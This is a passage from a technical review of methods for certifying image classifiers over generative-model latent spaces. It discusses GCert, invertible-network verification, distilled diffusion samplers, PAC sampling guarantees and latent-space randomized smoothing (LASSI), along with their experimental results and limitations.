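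The two tools also bound different sets. DeepG's ranges include every true rotation of the digit, while GCert's include only the images on the generator's line. Some of the 40% could therefore come from rotated digits that the generator fails to produce. Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around each generated digit and tested whether its angle, position or size stayed between the values at the two ends of the line. All 10,000 checks passed, which shows that the line doesn't overshoot those values, but not that it contains every correctly rotated digit.

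They also used the exact method to measure how far a digit can rotate before a classifier changes its label. The average over 100 digits was 41 degrees for a three-layer fully connected network and 90 degrees for a six-layer convolutional network trained partly on altered images. Each analysis took less than four seconds. On 500 road scenes with artificial fog, bound propagation proved that a steering network keeps its decision for 96% of scenes in light fog and 62% in heavy fog. In the remaining scenes, the network may actually change its decision, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it doesn't.

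A successful GCert proof covers every image on the line, but the line still has zero latent coverage. Yuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the line contains all the intended changes, such as every rotation up to 30 degrees, and no others. That claim relies on independence and continuity, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

### Leaving the decoder out of the calculation

Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, remove both the decoder and most of the classifier from the verified path. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and a task head H, which turns the features into a label. They then train an invertible network E that maps the features to a latent vector of the same length. The query becomes

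for all z in Z: H(E⁻¹(z)) = y.

The verifier passes the latent set backwards through E to get a set of features, then passes that set through H. The decoder helps train E and turns counterexamples into images, but it isn't part of the proof, so it can be as deep as necessary.

The latent set can be a line between the encodings of two photographs, a range along one latent dimension, or a box. For a VAE, the set contains values of the encoder's mean and spread, because the random draw that follows them has no inverse. In the tests, a single layer was enough for E, so E added little depth.

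In one experiment, Hanspal and Lomuscio used a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs that predicts gender from 128 × 128 pixel photographs. They tried to prove that the label stays the same along the line from a face to its mirror image, testing 100 lines with each method.

| Verified path | Activations | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 33 |
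| Deeper decoder and whole classifier | About 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 decoder and whole classifier | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | – |
| Invertible network, 64 latent numbers | 64 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Invertible network, 192 latent numbers | 256 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Invertible network, 392 latent numbers | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 |

The method also worked with larger classifiers. For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, it proved 92 to 96 of 100 lines on faces, traffic signs and rendered objects, in two to five seconds each.

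These figures overstate the gain, because the rows test different properties. Verifying a decoder pipeline proves something about images, while verifying the shorter path proves something about features, which can be much easier. If E and H were both affine, the set of latent vectors with a given label would be convex, so a line between two vectors with that label would always keep it and no verifier would be needed. The path with 64 activations has only one non-linear layer, so it is close to this case. On a smaller classifier, the number of proofs fell from 99 to 88 as the verified path grew from one non-linear layer to three, although it rose to 91 with four.

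Hanspal and Lomuscio consider the objection that the classifier helps to define the set on which they verify it. They reply that the early layers and E together form an encoder, as in any other latent-space method. This is reasonable, but the early layers are also part of the classifier to be verified. If they respond sharply to a half-turned head, the features of that image may lie far from the line, and the proof would miss the problem. To test this, Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the distance from the encodings of real intermediate poses to the line. The distances were mostly smaller than for an untrained latent space, but not zero.

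The gap between features and images also means that some counterexamples fail once decoded. When the whole classifier was run on the decoded images, 34% were real counterexamples for faces, 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed counterexamples raised these shares to 100%, 96% and 92%.

Verifying boxes remained difficult even without the decoder. With 32 latent dimensions, the largest box they could verify was ±0.01 in each dimension, and they could verify it for fewer than 10% of images. If the latent numbers were standard normal, a box of that size would contain at most a fraction of about 10⁻⁶⁷ of draws.

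The proof still holds for every feature vector in E⁻¹(Z), but its connection to images depends on measurements. Hanspal and Lomuscio add that training a good latent space may require retraining the classifier, in which case the proof applies only to the retrained version.

### Distilling a sampler into a few steps

A deterministic diffusion sampler is a fixed function from starting noise to an image, so a second network can learn to approximate it with a single forward pass. If F is the original sampler and S the copy, the simplest training objective is the average of ‖S(z) − F(z)‖² over random z. Progressive distillation does this in stages. In each round, the copy learns to do two steps of the original in one, then serves as the original for the next round. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

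The distilled copy S makes an image from one random vector in one pass, much like a GAN generator, so verifying C(S(z)) no longer requires unrolling the sampler. By the earlier estimate for CROWN, bounding a 50-step sampler takes about 2,500 times as long as bounding a single step, and distillation removes this factor.

The main difference from a GAN is the size of the latent vector. The copy keeps the sampler's starting noise as its input, so a 32 × 32 colour image still has 3,072 latent numbers, and a box needs a range of about ±4.3 for each to reach 95% coverage. In the earlier example with 32 × 32 grey images, replacing six denoiser calls with one reduces the exponent in Froese and colleagues' running time from 33,792 to 8 × 1,024 = 8,192. The exponent for a GAN generator with five latent numbers is 40. Some distilled samplers take two or more steps and add fresh noise between them, which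 makes the latent vector even larger.

Distilling a diffusion model doesn't automatically remove the layers that are hard to verify. The distilled copy often has the same architecture as the original denoiser, including attention and smooth activations. One could train a ReLU network as the copy instead, but a simpler network may make worse images. A latent diffusion model also keeps its decoder after distillation.

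The copy may also have to stretch its input sharply. Suppose that the images have one pixel, which is always close to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The sampler has to send negative noise to −1 and positive noise to 1. A continuous copy can do this only approximately, for example with

S(z) = max(−1, min(1, 100z)).

For z between −0.01 and 0.01, the output lies between the two real kinds of image. The original sampler can stretch this interval gradually over many steps, but the copy has to stretch it in one pass, and the slope of 100 also magnifies any looseness in the bounds.

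A proof about C(S(z)) applies only to the distilled copy S. Extending it to the original sampler F requires a bound ε and a proof that, for every z in Z, ‖S(z) − F(z)‖ ≤ ε and C gives every image within ε of S(z) the same label as S(z). Proving the bound means verifying F, which distillation was meant to avoid.

The loose bounds on the one-step robot controller from the previous section suggest that removing the extra steps may not be enough, though that controller isn't a distilled model.

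### Estimating the failure rate from samples

The one-pixel generator also shows how a proof for all z can fail because of rare images. Suppose the classifier is wrong only on images between −1 and 1. No proof is possible on a latent set that contains zero, but only about 0.8% of random draws produce such an image, so the classifier would satisfy someone who can tolerate a 1% failure rate.

If n independent draws of z all satisfy the property, the failure rate is below α with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

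(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 draws with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A slow sampler makes each draw take longer but doesn't increase the number needed. The draws must come from the distribution the claim is about.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, use a diffusion model to get a guarantee of this form, known as probably approximately correct (PAC). They predict which states a physical system can reach at each moment, such as the positions and speeds of an oscillator. They train a denoiser on simulated trajectories, then use it to recognise states instead of generating them. They add a little noise to a state, estimate that noise with the denoiser, and measure the squared error. States that resemble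 the training data have small errors, so the predicted reachable set contains every state whose error is below a threshold.

Scoring a state takes 24 passes through the denoiser, all at low noise levels, without running the sampler. Huang and colleagues score states that they kept out of training and pick the lowest threshold that passes a statistical test. With at least 80% confidence over all time steps together, at most 0.1% of the system's states at each step, weighted by probability, then fall outside the set.

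The guarantee assumes that the held-out states at each time step are independent draws from the system's own distribution. It holds even if the denoiser is poor, though the predicted set is then larger than necessary. For the oscillator, Huang and colleagues simulated a million trajectories and set aside 200,000 of them to choose the thresholds at 300 time steps. The share of missed states was 0.08% whether they used 10 trajectories or a million, but the overlap between the predicted and true sets rose from 0.07 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. A normalizing flow reached an overlap of 0.69, and they attribute the lower score to its difficulty with separate clusters.

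The guarantee is doubtful for their largest example, a simulated chemical reaction with 8,192 numbers per state. They simulated 10,000 trajectories, which leaves 2,000 held-out states for each of 50 time steps. For 80% confidence overall, the test at each step may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.2/50 = 0.004. But if the true miss rate were 0.1%, 2,000 states would contain no misses with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. Even zero misses therefore isn't enough to pass the test as they describe it, and passing would take at least 5,519 states per step. The miss rate did stay within the limit in 491 of 500 random splits of the data, so the set may well be good enough, but these splits don't prove it.

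More confidence would not take many more samples. With no misses, 99% confidence over the same 50 steps would need 8,513 states per step.

Huang and colleagues don't verify a classifier. Proving a property of C for every state in their predicted set would bring back the original difficulty, because the verifier would have to encode the denoiser to determine which states are in the set. For a classifier, it is simpler to draw z at random, run C(G(z)) and count the failures.

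### Smoothing in the latent space of a flow

Randomized smoothing can cover every point on a latent line without analysing any layer of the network. It replaces a classifier C with a smoothed version, which adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to its input many times, runs C on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p > ½ under the noise, it stays the same for every input within a distance of

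σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal number. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, this distance is 2.33. The rule works for any C. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the noise distribution, which can lower the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, and this stays above one half within the stated distance. Since p comes from samples, the result has a small chance of being wrong.

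*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify that a classifier gives the same answer for all versions of a face that differ only in an attribute such as skin tone. Its method, LASSI, encodes many photographs with the flow Glow, then subtracts the average latent vector of faces without the attribute from the average of faces with it to get a direction a. The versions of a face with latent vector z are the points z + t·a with |t| ≤ ε.

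A network R turns each latent vector into a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C turns the representation into a label. LASSI first smooths R by adding noise to t and finding the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. From the samples, it computes a distance D such that the smoothed representation moves by at most D anywhere on the line. It then smooths C and computes how far the representation can move before the label may change. If that distance is greater than D, every point on the line gets the same label. If the two smoothing steps fail with probabilities α₁ and α₂, the certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂.

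This check doesn't run Glow's decoder, because R takes latent vectors as input. The exponentials in Glow's coupling layers, which a ReLU verifier can't represent exactly, therefore don't affect it. The result still applies to images because Glow is invertible, so encoding the image G(z′) returns exactly z′.

| Method | Exceptions that the guarantee allows | Chance that the guarantee is wrong |
|---|---|---|
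| Proof for all z in Z | None in Z | None, if the verifier is correct |
| LASSI | None on the line | At most α₁ + α₂ for each photograph |
| Random draws of z | A share α of all draws | At most δ |

Peychev and colleagues tested 312 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, and testing each one took up to six seconds. On detecting smiles, they certified 0.6% of faces for changes in skin tone with ordinary training. Adding altered images to the training data raised this to 12.2%. LASSI also trains R to keep the representations along each line close together, which raised it to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. For combined changes in skin tone, age and hair colour, they certified 86.5% of faces with LASSI and none with ordinary training.

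A certified label is constant but may be wrong. In a harder test, LASSI had to assign faces to one of nine age groups, with race as the attribute. It certified 65.9% of faces but had an accuracy of 41.5%, so at least 24% of the faces had a wrong certified label.

LASSI certifies a new system that has to run Glow's encoder, R and C with added noise, so it can't certify an existing image classifier as it stands. The confidence applies to each photograph separately, so if α₁ and α₂ were both 1%, up to about six of 312 certificates could be wrong on average.

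Yuan and colleagues reject probabilistic guarantees for uses such as autonomous driving, because a certified network might still fail. But more samples can make α₁ and α₂ very small, and a mismatch between the generator and real images may be a much larger source of error. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may not always hold in the real world, because Glow's line may leave out faces that a person would consider similar. A deterministic proof over the same line would also leave them out.
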